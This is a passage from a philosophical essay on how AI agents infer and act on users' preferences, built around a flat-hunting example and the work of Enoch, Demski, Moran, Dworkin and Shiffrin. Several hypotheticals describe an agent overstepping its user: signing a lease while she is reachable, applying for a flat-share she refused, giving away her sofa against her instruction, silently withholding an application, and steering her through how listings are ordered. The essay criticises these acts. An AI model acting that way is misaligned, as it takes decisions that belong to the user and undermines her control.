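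If she were indifferent between A and B, as a defender of purification could say, she would have to prefer A once it had one extra square metre. But many people would still find the choice just as hard. Thoma makes a similar point about flats C and D. If other flats in D's building came in every size, expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, would require an exact size at which they became better than C, but a renter's desires may not determine one.

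Alternatively, the defender could insist that an exact answer exists but is hidden from her. Some philosophers hold that vague words such as "tasteful" have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Even if they are right, this would not help an agent much, because it could not find the boundary either.

The defender might also claim that a person always has only one rational way to make her preferences precise. Thoma compares this to the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational opinion. That view is plausible partly because it allows people to suspend judgement when the evidence is unclear. Expected utility theory requires a renter to rank any two flats, so the claim that her desires always support only one ranking is much less plausible.

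Finally, the defender could use some other standard to fill the gap, such as health or caution with money. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to do this, but the result would no longer measure only what the person wants. She suspects economists already do this without saying so. For example, they tend to assume that people who choose unhealthy food really prefer the healthy option. An agent's designer could easily do the same by treating every long commute as a mistake.

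Thoma shows that a person's interests may be indeterminate, but not how often they are. Her claim that no psychological fact settles many of these cases is a hypothesis, as she says herself about attitudes to risk. It is plausible for flats A and B, but not for a choice between two identical flats at different rents. In cases between these, an agent will often be unable to tell whether the flat-hunter has a preference it hasn't found yet or has none. Asking more questions may help. If the flat-hunter's answers converge as she learns about the flats, that is some evidence that she had a preference to find, although practice alone can also make answers consistent, as Plott's critics pointed out.

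### Ranking only what is clear

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious criterion in 2009. It ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, it leaves the two unranked.

Suppose the flat-hunter's agent has found three flats: a quiet one for £1,450, the one near her sister for £1,560, and the ground-floor flat beside the main road. When she sees all forty listings, she filters by price and picks the quiet flat. When she sees only these three, she picks the one near her sister. She has chosen each of these two flats when the other was available, so the criterion does not rank them. But she has never chosen the ground-floor flat when either was available, so it ranks below both.

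Her answers therefore rule out one flat, but don't establish which of the other two to take. The agent could show her both answers and ask which she stands by. If she is busy, it could book viewings of both flats, or look for one that is quiet, near her sister and within her budget. If she has told it to decide without her, it can pick either, but should tell her that her answers did not determine the choice.

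A practical weakness of the criterion is that a single stray click can remove a ranking, so an agent can rank fewer options the more it asks. If she picks her preferred flat 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that she will pick the other one at least once in ten repetitions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest setting aside suspect choices, meaning those people made when something impaired their ability to take in information or act on their decisions. As Infante and colleagues observe, this brings back a form of purification. The agent could reasonably discard an answer she gave after misreading £1,560 as £1,060. It would have less justification for discarding the choice she made from the long list using a price filter, since people often have good reasons to stick to a budget. Someone still has to decide which choices count as mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong found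 that behaviour alone could not settle this.

Even with this weakness, Thoma considers the approach more faithful to what people want than a complete ranking, and it can still support action where their choices agree. Software could similarly keep every scoring rule that fits a person's answers reasonably well. The tenant's two answers about rooms and commuting allowed any rate between 10 and 40 minutes a room. If one flat scored highest at every rate in that range, the agent could recommend it, and if the best flat depended on the rate, the agent could ask her. Such a range can exist because the agent doesn't know the tenant's rate or because she hasn't settled on one. More questions will usually narrow it in the first case, but in the second she may just make up an answer.

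### The case for imposing consistency

An agent that copies inconsistent choices can also fail the person it serves. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that people are fairly good at defining rational rules but bad at following them. Their main example is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. People often break this rule even though they fully agree with it, especially when they have many options to keep track of. An AI that imitated them would repeat these mistakes instead of supporting their interests.

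Inconsistency can also be expensive, as it was for the woman who kept losing £3 on her gambles. This is a good reason for a renter to avoid cycling from C to D to E and back, but a weaker reason to assign her a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues note that someone who never exchanges what she has also cannot be exploited this way, even though no ranking would explain her choices. The renter could likewise stop looking once she has signed a lease.

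Rodemann and colleagues recommend building rules such as transitivity into the AI. They describe a method by Jansen and others in which the program fills in whatever follows from each answer and never asks about those pairs. Ten flats make 45 pairs, but a program that relies on transitivity can rank the flats with at most 25 comparisons. The ranking is also certain to be consistent, because the program never asks a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones.

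That guarantee can hide inconsistent preferences. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers C to D, D to E, and E to C. If the program asks her only about the first two pairs, it will infer that she prefers C to E.

| Questions asked | Her answers | Filled in by the program | Flat ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or D, then D or E | D, then E | E over C | E |
| D or E, then C or E | E, then C | C over D | C |
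| C or E, then C or D | C, then D | D over E | D |

Each set of questions gives a consistent ranking with a different winner, and each time she would have rejected the answer the program filled in. If the program chose its questions at random, where she lived would depend on chance.

This is consistent with Rodemann and colleagues' claim that such violations are often due to a lack of oversight. If the flat-hunter made one careless click among forty, filling in the answers would do her little harm and save her time. But the program cannot tell a careless click from a circular preference if it never asks the third question. It would be safer for the program to ask a few of the questions it would otherwise skip, particularly about the flats near the top of her ranking, and show her any contradiction.

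### What people do when they see the contradiction

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described catching himself in a contradiction of this kind. The French economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between two gambles in each of two situations:

- In the first, he could have $500,000 for certain, or an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, he could have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

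Savage chose the certain money in the first situation and the larger prize in the second, which violated his own theory. He then imagined each gamble as a draw from 100 tickets. In each situation, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other 11 should matter, and those 11 offer the same choice in both situations. He decided he preferred the safer prize on those 11 tickets, changed his second choice, and said he had corrected an error.

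He could also have become consistent by changing his first choice. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with how he resolved the conflict, but find no reason to think it was the only correct way.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to choose between lotteries for them. Six of the rules were axioms, the basic rules of consistent choice, including transitivity. Six others were their opposites, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants' decisions could affect how much money they earned. They accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

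Participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. In 47% of cases people changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict in place.

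In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. After the students saw their inconsistencies and reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms.

These results count against the view that people's inconsistencies always express what they want. Many people wanted to follow a rule, broke it, and changed their answers when they noticed. But showing people a conflict may itself push them to remove it. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, and their counts include people who accepted the opposite of one of the rules and then broke it. These people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule in 25 of 124 cases, about 20%. Few people accepted such rules, and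 those who did may have been confused, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that some of the 47% changed their answers for reasons other than the rule's appeal.

Bayle and colleagues also found that people were clearly more willing to revise for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases. One was transitivity, and the other was the rule that adding or removing an option you don't choose should not change which of the remaining options you pick. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, but with a smaller effect. For independence, the rule that Savage had broken, Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study found that people revised 31% of the time for both the rule and its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may find violations of the more complicated rules hard to recognise, even when someone points them out.

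Other researchers have shown people the arguments for the independence axiom directly, and many still violated it, as many did in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both approaches involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". A person who revises her answers after such a lesson may have recognised a mistake or deferred to the teacher.

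Even a sincere revision does not show that the person had the new preference all along. If the flat-hunter sees that her choices between C, D and E are circular, she might drop her preference for C over E because she now realises that she needs the space, or she might just pick a flat to end the search. Either way she now has a consistent ranking, and the agent has a better reason to use it than to use a ranking it worked out for her, because she has seen the conflict and chosen how to resolve it. An agent that only predicts how she would revise lacks that reason, and the experiments suggest that its prediction would often be wrong. People did not revise at all in more than a third of the conflicts that Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them.

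## Does acting on what a person would want respect her autonomy?

Suppose the flat-hunter's agent correctly predicts that if she saw her conflicting answers side by side, she would choose the flat near her sister. Another renter is interested, so the agent signs the lease while she is in a meeting, even though she has her phone with her. She likes the flat and agrees that she would have chosen it. She may still feel that the agent has taken something from her, and whether she is right depends on what autonomy is.

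The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) argues that people who appeal to autonomy may be concerned about either *non-alienation* or *sovereignty*. A person has non-alienation to the extent that her life fits her own deep commitments, and she has sovereignty over a matter if she gets the last word on it.

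Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner, and his daughter refuses to pass it because she worries about his health. He tells her he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway. If she still refuses, she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, since he has none about salt, but she overrules him on something that is his to decide. In the same way, the agent may have violated the flat-hunter's sovereignty even if the home found for her fits her commitments perfectly.

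### Consent that nobody gave

The agent could reply that she would have agreed. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*, which is consent that a person has not given but would give under specified conditions. Enoch's main example is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, and it seems to matter that she would have consented if she had been awake.

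It is hard to say why hypothetical consent matters. One objection is that it is not consent. Consent is a power to make something permissible, and a power has no effect until somebody uses it. A person who would have consented, but didn't, has not used that power.

Enoch calls another objection the transitivity argument. Applied to the patient, it runs as follows:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent to it.
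2. The patient would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the underlying reasons.
5. So the patient's hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

If this is right, the flat-hunter's agent should defend signing the lease by saying that living near her sister is good for her, or that she cares about her sister, rather than by saying that she would have agreed.

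The two objections are harder to answer together. If defenders say that hypothetical consent matters because it involves the person's will, they have to explain how her will can count when she never exercised it. If they say instead that it matters because it reflects her reasons, the transitivity argument suggests that we can appeal to those reasons directly, without the consent.

### Enoch's reply

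Enoch accepts the transitivity argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. Suppose a substance affects a cell because it dissolves in water. Its physical structure makes it soluble, but several other structures would have done so too, with the same effect on the cell. Solubility is therefore the better explanation, even though it depends on something more basic. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed whichever of these reasons she would have had, then the transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.

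The case for acting on what a person would consent to is stronger for some hypothetical conditions than others. If we ask what she would consent to if she were conscious, we leave her reasons up to her, but if we ask what she would consent to if she were rational, we are largely deciding which reasons are good ones, and her consent may well play no part in the justification. An agent therefore has a better justification for acting on what the flat-hunter would choose if she had seen a new listing than on what she would choose if her preferences were consistent and free of error.

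To answer the objection about unused powers, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. We want water because it quenches thirst, which hypothetical water cannot do. But if hypothetical consent serves the purpose for which we want actual consent, it may be an adequate substitute. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that consent matters because autonomy matters, since a person with no power to decide what others may do with her body or property could hardly shape her own life. So we have to check whether hypothetical consent serves each aspect of autonomy.

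Enoch approaches non-alienation by comparing two other unconscious patients. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Neither would consent if awake, but Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least much more troubling. The Christian Scientist stands by her refusal and wants it to guide what happens to her, whereas the other patient would probably be glad to be rid of his fear. Overriding her refusal is, in Enoch's words, "an assault on the self". The hypothetical consent that counts is therefore what a person would agree to under conditions that bring out the desires she identifies with and filter out the rest.

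One might object that only her deep commitments now matter, and not her hypothetical consent. Enoch answers that the doctor does not treat Christian Science as a reason for anything. A Jehovah's Witness would have the same claim on the doctor for different reasons. The commitment matters because it is the patient's own, and saying this is very close to saying that she would have refused. But the commitment and the hypothetical consent can conflict, as when a devout Christian Scientist would have lost her nerve and asked for the blood. Enoch admits that he is unsure what doctors should do if such a patient is unconscious. He suspects that her case differs both from that of a believer who would have held firm and from that of someone with no objection. If so, her commitment and her hypothetical consent each carry some weight.

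So hypothetical consent can sometimes answer a concern about non-alienation, but Enoch thinks it can never answer one about sovereignty. Once the man has insisted on the salt, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. A dictator who ruled exactly in line with his subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictator, because they would have no say.

Sovereignty may leave room for small corrections. If a composer has apparently written a wrong note, a copyist who fixes it may be respecting her authority over the score. But if she insists that the note is right, the copyist cannot change it and claim to be respecting her authority, even if the change would suit her style. Likewise, an agent can read "£15,000 a month" as a mistake for £1,500, but cannot read "nothing over £1,500" as allowing £1,560 on the grounds that the client would have accepted the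 higher figure.

The patient could not decide anything while unconscious, so her sovereignty was not at stake in the same way. The flat-hunter could have answered her phone and decided for herself. Her agent's prediction may show that the flat does not alienate her, but the agent still took the decision from her.

Asking her may not be enough either. Enoch argues in *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024) that the full value of autonomy requires a person to achieve non-alienation because of her sovereignty. He is criticising nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. Suppose the agent puts the flat near her sister at the top of the list, knowing that she nearly always takes the first one. She gets a home that fits her commitments (non-alienation), and she had the last word (sovereignty). But the home fits because of how the agent ordered the list,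 and her own judgement had little to do with it. Enoch compares this to the theory of knowledge, where a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

### When her commitments are vague or new

The Christian Scientist is an easy case for Enoch because her commitment settles whether she would accept a transfusion. The flat-hunter is deeply committed both to her sister and to having a life of her own. She might agree to the nearby flat after a pleasant Sunday together and refuse it after a difficult one. If Thoma is right that nothing has to settle such trade-offs, then whether she "would consent" has no answer until somebody specifies the day, and that person is then choosing the answer for her. Counting only the desires she identifies with, as Enoch proposes, does not help, because she identifies with both.

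His reply still works for options that her commitments clearly exclude. A room 200 miles away in a house shared with five strangers would give her neither closeness nor independence, so an agent that rejected it on her behalf would respect what she cares about. But neither the nearby flat nor the quiet one would alienate her. The only remaining question about her autonomy is who decides, and we cannot answer it by working out what she would consent to.

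Most narrow queries don't involve deep commitments. How many minutes of commuting a tenant would accept for an extra room is much more like the salt example. The agent can settle it if she doesn't care who does, but if she does care, the agent cannot overrule her on the grounds that nothing important to her was at stake.

Asking someone about her values may also create a commitment. Suppose an agent asks the flat-hunter how much she needs a home entirely her own, and she starts to think of herself as someone who needs independence. The agent then finds her a distant flat and cites her commitment to justify the choice. Her endorsement is sincere, but the agent's question helped produce it.

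Enoch (2020) has since argued that a preference can fail to be autonomous even if the person fully endorses it. He holds that this is true of adaptive preferences, which people form because some options are open to them and others are not, when injustice shaped them. Richard Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) raises two problems for this view. The first is a counterexample. A gay man in a homophobic society prizes self-reliance but joins an activist group because he cannot fight the oppression alone. In time he comes to value working with others for its own sake. Oppression shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous.

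His other problem is that the test may be circular. He imagines a society that exerts exactly the pressures needed to create the preferences it will then satisfy. On Enoch's test, whether those preferences are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive, which in turn depends partly on whether the preferences are suspect.

An agent that influences someone's wishes and then fulfils them raises a smaller version of this difficulty. Few questionnaires are unjust, so few would fail Enoch's test, and the flat-hunter's satisfaction with the distant flat doesn't show whether the agent met wishes she already had or changed them. Pettigrew's example of the activist still gives a reason not to dismiss every commitment with an awkward origin. If the flat-hunter's new idea of independence lasts, there is good reason to count it as hers, but when she first expresses it, the agent should not treat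 it as something she wanted deep down.

### What "A or B?" permits

Suppose the agent shows her photographs of a damp flat and a noisy one, and she taps the noisy one. If the agent had asked which she liked better, the tap is *evidence* about her that the agent can use to adjust its estimates. A groan at the damp flat would also be evidence, because a reaction can be evidence whether or not she intends to communicate anything.

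If the agent had asked which flat it should arrange to view, the same tap would be an *instruction*, and the agent would fail her if it did nothing. If it had asked which of the two landlords it could send her payslips to, the tap would be *consent*. The agent would be allowed to send them, which would otherwise wrong her, but not required to. If it found out that the landlord was a fraud, it could withhold the payslips without disobeying her.

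The screen may look the same in all three cases, but what her tap counts as depends on what she could reasonably think the question was for. A designer who collects her taps as evidence and later treats them as permission has changed their purpose after she made them.

Even if a person's answer counts as consent, it covers less than it seems to. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) compares a man who pays off someone who is threatening him with violence and a man who hires a bodyguard. Both pay because of the same threat, but only the bodyguard is entitled to the money. Enoch explains the difference by arguing that a person consents to one thing rather than another, and often leaves the alternative unstated.

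When the agent asked the flat-hunter to choose between the noisy flat and the damp one, her tap showed only that she preferred the noisy one of the two. She wasn't asked whether she would take it over another week of searching or a third flat she hasn't seen yet. Because the agent chose what she compared the noisy flat with, it can't take her tap as permission to sign.

A goal fitted to many such answers goes further beyond what she said. The designer settled on 25 minutes of commuting per room, and the tenant cannot have consented to a number she has never seen. More answers would make the goal a better prediction, but however accurate it became, she still would not have given permission.

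An accurate inference about what someone wants does not by itself give permission to act on it, though one could object that people act on unapproved inferences about each other all the time. If you ask a friend to book your tickets and she has noticed that you like window seats, she will book you one, and you would find it odd if she asked first. Her permission comes from your friendship and your request, not from your past choices of seat, and it covers only the sort of thing you would expect her to decide. If she used the same observations to book you a holiday, she could not defend it by saying they were accurate.

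Permission given in one area of life is equally hard to extend to another. Enoch points out that letting a good driver use your car does not give a bad driver permission to use it. Consent applies to particular people and particular acts. Suppose an agent helping a woman find a flat learns from her answers that she does not mind a long commute. It concludes that she places little value on her time and books her the slow train to a funeral. This prediction is weak, because an hour with a podcast on the way to work is not like an hour on the way to a funeral. But even if the prediction were good, she gave those answers to find a flat, so she has not agreed to the agent using them to book her trains or passing them to an insurer.

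She could authorise the goal by adopting it, provided she knows what she is adopting. The agent might tell her that it plans to count an extra room as worth 25 minutes of commuting, and show her one flat that this would rule in and one that it would rule out. She could then accept or change the figure, and say whether the agent may use it only for a shortlist or also to make an offer, and until when. An "approve?" button alone would achieve little, because consenting means accepting one option over another. She also needs to see what the agent would do under a different figure.

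She could also authorise the agent without adopting any goal. If she says "Use your judgement, up to £1,600, until Friday", the agent may act on its best guess, and she is partly responsible for trusting it, but the guess is still not a statement of her values.

### A robot that waits for consent

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has sketched what a machine built around consent might be like. He starts with a golem that suffers at every moment but says it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about suffering might kill it, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences would spare it. A friend of Demski's would also spare it, but on the grounds that its life is nobody else's business.

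Demski adds the example of a confused golem to separate respect for preferences from respect for autonomy. The golem hates every moment and would prefer to die, but it cannot admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. It might eventually realise the truth if it thought long enough. Demski argues that preserving its autonomy means leaving it alive. One might talk with it about what it wants, but should not try to convince it that it wants to die. In Enoch's terms, killing it might fit its deeper wishes but would violate its sovereignty.

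Demski then imagines a household robot that acts only on informed consent. It does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants it to do something and understands the consequences. At first it only sits in the house and watches, which it must do to tell what she consents to. Because the packaging has prominent warnings, it assumes she accepts this, but it may switch itself off if it infers that she doesn't understand. Even asking her to clarify a command requires permission, so the instruction booklet advises her to grant it at the start.

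She can also invite the robot to discuss how they might work together. It then asks what she likes and what she finds difficult, and suggests ways to help. It does not choose questions to learn as much as possible about her values, although that might be the most useful thing it could do. Many people dislike discussing certain subjects, and she would not expect such probing questions in a talk about chores. Even asking whether a subject is off limits may be unwelcome. The robot also has to be careful about what it infers, because she may let slip enough for it to work out something she never agreed to share.

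Few other proposals for learning what people value treat inference itself as a possible intrusion. By this robot's standards, the software that inferred motives from screenshots would be a problem even if it got every motive right. An agent helping a woman look for a flat could notice from her messages that her marriage is in trouble. That would be highly relevant to how many bedrooms she needs, but she asked for help with flats, and the agent would usually do better to ask how many people will be living there.

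Demski lets the robot infer consent. If it knows that its owner takes cream in her coffee, it should add the cream. If it needed explicit consent for everything, she would have to approve every movement of its arm. An explicit "yes" can also fail to be consent, for instance if she says it under duress. On important matters, Demski requires the robot to be more confident that she consents, which in practice would mean asking her.

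He concedes that this brings back most of the original problem. To know whether she has given informed consent, the robot must infer both what she believes and what she wants, and it would have the same difficulty telling a preference from a mistake. It also has to decide which consequences she needs to understand. She need not know that any trip to buy bananas will slightly alter the weather, but she would need to know if the robot had picked its route to set off a chain of hurricanes and an economic collapse.

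A reader objected that autonomy is just one more value. An AI that learned all of a person's values would learn how much she cares about having her own say and would respect it to that extent, so the reader saw no reason to impose autonomy on someone who doesn't care about it. Demski answered that respect for autonomy is a safeguard in case the learning goes wrong. Because she has to understand what she is asking for, the AI cannot easily fulfil her request in a way that would horrify her. It also has less scope to manipulate her into wanting whatever is easiest to provide, since manipulation usually involves deception. He thought it plausible that a system with built-in respect for autonomy would behave differently over time from one that traded autonomy off against other values. Another reader thought consent might be easier for an AI to learn than the whole of human values.

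The objection has some force, because people value having a say to different degrees, and some would happily give up most of it. But a system has to learn how much someone values her autonomy from the same doubtful evidence as everything else. If its estimate is too low, it will overrule her and may then dismiss her complaint as a mistake. Demski's robot is more likely to err by doing nothing. The flat-hunter may lose the flat to someone else while it waits, but she can usually see that it is idle and tell it to act.

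### Making up one's mind

If a model can predict a person's choice of flat better than she can, it may seem that she has no special authority over what she values, and that asking her is only a courtesy.

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Richard Moran (2004) explains why this would not follow. He distinguishes two kinds of questions people ask about their own minds. "What is it that I feel about him?" can be a theoretical question, which someone answers by discovering a feeling she already has. "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?" is usually a deliberative question, which she answers by coming to a conclusion. To say whether she believes it will rain, she considers the weather, not her own psychology.

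Likewise, if someone asks the flat-hunter whether she wants to live near her sister, she will normally think about her sister rather than count how often she has phoned her. When she reaches a conclusion, she is making up her mind, which is why her answer has an authority that nobody else's has. Philosophers call this first-person authority. A model that forecast her decision perfectly would still lack this authority, because it would not have made the decision.

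She also cannot make up her mind just by reading the forecast. If she chooses the nearby flat because she has learned that she will, she still has no view about whether it is worth living near her sister. Moran describes a woman in therapy who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone, but who does not find that he betrayed her when she thinks about what he did. She knows about her resentment much as she might know about a stranger's. Similarly, a person could have no reason to doubt a report of her inferred values and still not recognise them as her own.

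Moran's account also explains why quick answers have so little authority. A woman who picks one of two flats on a screen while waiting for a bus has hardly made up her mind about how she wants to live. So if the agent tells her that she values space more than time, she can disagree without contradicting herself.

The philosopher Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control largely form our minds. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, agreed that people form few of their beliefs by explicit reasoning, and described the capacity to do so as "partial, fragile, and imperfect". A person has first-person authority only to the extent that her reasons determine her attitudes. If the flat-hunter decides every January that she wants somewhere quiet, and every spring takes a flat above a bar, her agent has grounds to doubt that her next decision will do much to determine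 what she wants.

Moran borrows a harder case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a gambler has resolved to stop. He would be foolish to ignore his record, which suggests that he will be gambling again by the weekend. But if he treats his resolution as just one more piece of evidence about what he will do, he is no longer resolving anything. An agent that manages his money could reasonably use the record to predict a relapse and warn him. But the agent would be wrong to conclude from the record that he values gambling and set aside a budget for it.

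Corbi (2007) argues that Moran draws too sharp a line between observing oneself and deciding, and that much of what Moran describes as movement between the two takes place within deliberation. This seems right about ordinary life. If the agent points out that the flat-hunter has turned down every flat with a shared garden, she may start to think about neighbours and realise she is tired of being polite to people on her own doorstep. She has learned something from her record and made up her mind in the same few minutes. The agent may have predicted all of this, but she now has a reason she can give to the next letting agent, or reconsider when she sees a garden she likes.

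## Is acting on inferred values paternalistic?

The agent could also have dropped the flats with shared gardens from the list without mentioning them. That would have saved the flat-hunter some viewings but denied her the chance to think about neighbours. Many people would call this paternalistic, though philosophers disagree about what the word covers.

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines acting paternalistically as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

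Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, is about judgement more than liberty. On her view, someone acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's, on matters that concern that person's interests or are otherwise legitimately that person's to control, because they regard their own judgement as in some respect better. A program probably has no view of its own judgement, but we can ask why its designer had it act as it did.

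### Four cases

| What the agent does | Paternalistic for Dworkin? | Paternalistic for Shiffrin? |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a gap: she did not say when she could view flats, so it books Saturday mornings | No | No |
| Corrects a slip: she gave her old office's postcode, so it searches near the new one | Arguably | No |
| Overrides a stable answer: she has refused flat-shares for two months, but it applies for one because it predicts she will be lonely alone | Yes | Yes |
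| Chooses what she sees: it lists central flats first because its designer thinks she would be better off there | Probably not | Yes |

When the agent books the viewings, it doesn't interfere with her choices or override her judgement, because she had not made one. Groll's account helps explain why this help is acceptable. He thinks a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts purely for that adult's good, unless they authorise someone else to. People often give this authorisation implicitly, which is why gifts and surprise parties usually wrong nobody. Asking an agent to find a flat authorises it to do a good deal. But people leave some choices open deliberately. If she hasn't chosen an area because she wants to talk to her sister first, an agent that chooses one because it can judge better is making a decision she had kept for herself.

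It is less clear whether correcting the postcode is paternalistic. The agent blocks a search she ordered, without asking and for her benefit, so it arguably meets Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. For Shiffrin, the agent is carrying out her judgement, since a wrong postcode was never part of it. Dworkin discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A "soft" paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he did. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. The agent can ask "do you mean the new office?", so it has less excuse for acting silently.

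Both definitions count the flat-share application as paternalistic, though it might still be justified. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, proposes that regulators should presume in favour of respecting choices that concern only the chooser, provided they are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. A stable answer can fail that test, because a person can stay misinformed for two months. This possibility gives the agent a good reason to tell her what flat-shares are like now, but little reason to apply for one.

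The definitions differ most over what the agent shows her. She can still scroll to all forty listings, so the agent has not obviously interfered with her liberty. Dworkin says that even a warning on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and he doubts that nudges are paternalistic in his sense. If the agent deleted the flats with shared gardens, his verdict would depend on whether she had a right to know about them. Under Shiffrin's definition, the verdict depends on why the agent put the central flats first. The agent is serving her judgement if it did so because they have the short commute she asked for, but replacing it if it did so because its designer believes that people enjoy city centres more than they expect to, even if she can easily scroll past them.

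Dworkin's and Shiffrin's definitions can also disagree when the agent isn't trying to benefit her. Suppose she tells the agent to offer her old sofa to a cousin, but it gives the sofa to a charity that needs it more. The agent didn't do this for her good, so the act fails Dworkin's third condition. But Shiffrin's definition covers it, because the sofa was hers to give and the agent acted on its own, supposedly better, judgement about who should have it.

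An agent can also act paternalistically by withholding help. Groll describes Fatima, who is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts without earplugs. Her friend Rob hides his car keys so that she can't take his car to another concert. Rob has a right to keep his car at home, but Groll thinks he wrongs her because he acts for her good without caring whether she wants him to. An agent that doesn't send someone's application for a damp flat, and doesn't say so, is harder to defend than Rob, who had never agreed to help Fatima get to the concert.

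Shiffrin's definition seems to suit AI agents better, since they mostly influence people through what they draft, rank and leave out, and seldom need to block anything. But it is harder to apply, because we have to know the designer's reasons and agree on which matters are the person's own. Dworkin prefers to define paternalism without such moral terms where possible. People who disagree about whether an act is justified can then still agree on whether it is paternalistic.

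### Means and ends

*Means paternalism* is interfering with someone's choice in order to serve the ends she already has. Dworkin's examples show why it seems milder than other kinds. If a man is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, a means paternalist would restrain him. If he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important, his mistake is about values, and the means paternalist would have to leave him alone.

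In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) defends this kind of paternalism and compares it to a GPS device, which can find a better route than the driver but lets her choose the destination. The economist Robert Sugden (2017) rejects the comparison in his reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*. He says that if hired expertise such as a GPS, a road atlas or a car mechanic counts as paternalistic, the concept loses any useful meaning. Sugden is right on Dworkin's definition, because the driver asked for directions.

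A GPS is a poor comparison for an agent that infers a person's goal, because a driver tells the GPS her destination, whereas the agent infers the goal from her past choices. If someone looking for a flat complains that the agent is searching the wrong part of the city, it cannot reply that it interfered only with how she pursues her goal, because she is disputing its view of what her goal is.

Even when an agent knows the flat-hunter's ends, it can be hard to tell whether it is serving them or overriding them. Davies discusses people who have a worthwhile end and the best means to it, but whose chance of success seems too low to justify the risk. Suppose the flat-hunter wants to wait for a flat she has a one in twenty chance of getting, while good alternatives disappear. Her agent may agree that it is the best flat and that waiting is the only way to get it. If the agent accepts another flat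 for her anyway, it is in effect deciding how much the best one should be worth to her.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks why, if we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it. One answer is that people usually welcome help with means, as the man at the window presumably would. But some people like finding their own way, and an agent can normally ask whether they want help.

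### If some influence is unavoidable

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the best-known case for nudges. In their example, people in a cafeteria tend to take the food at eye level, so any arrangement the manager chooses will make some choices more likely. The manager may as well choose one that makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Nobody loses an option, and prices stay the same.

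The same argument seems to apply to elicitation. An agent has to decide which flat to show the flat-hunter first, and whether to ask her for a choice, a score or a sentence. Both decisions affect her answers, so it is unfair to blame a designer merely for influencing her. It is also unfair to reject a format for being imperfect without proposing a better one.

Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not permit a designer to choose a format *because* it produces a particular answer. A ballot paper has to list the candidates in some order, but the official who prints it may not use that as a reason to put a friend first. The official can draw lots or vary the order between districts, so the direction and strength of the influence are partly up to whoever designs the ballot.

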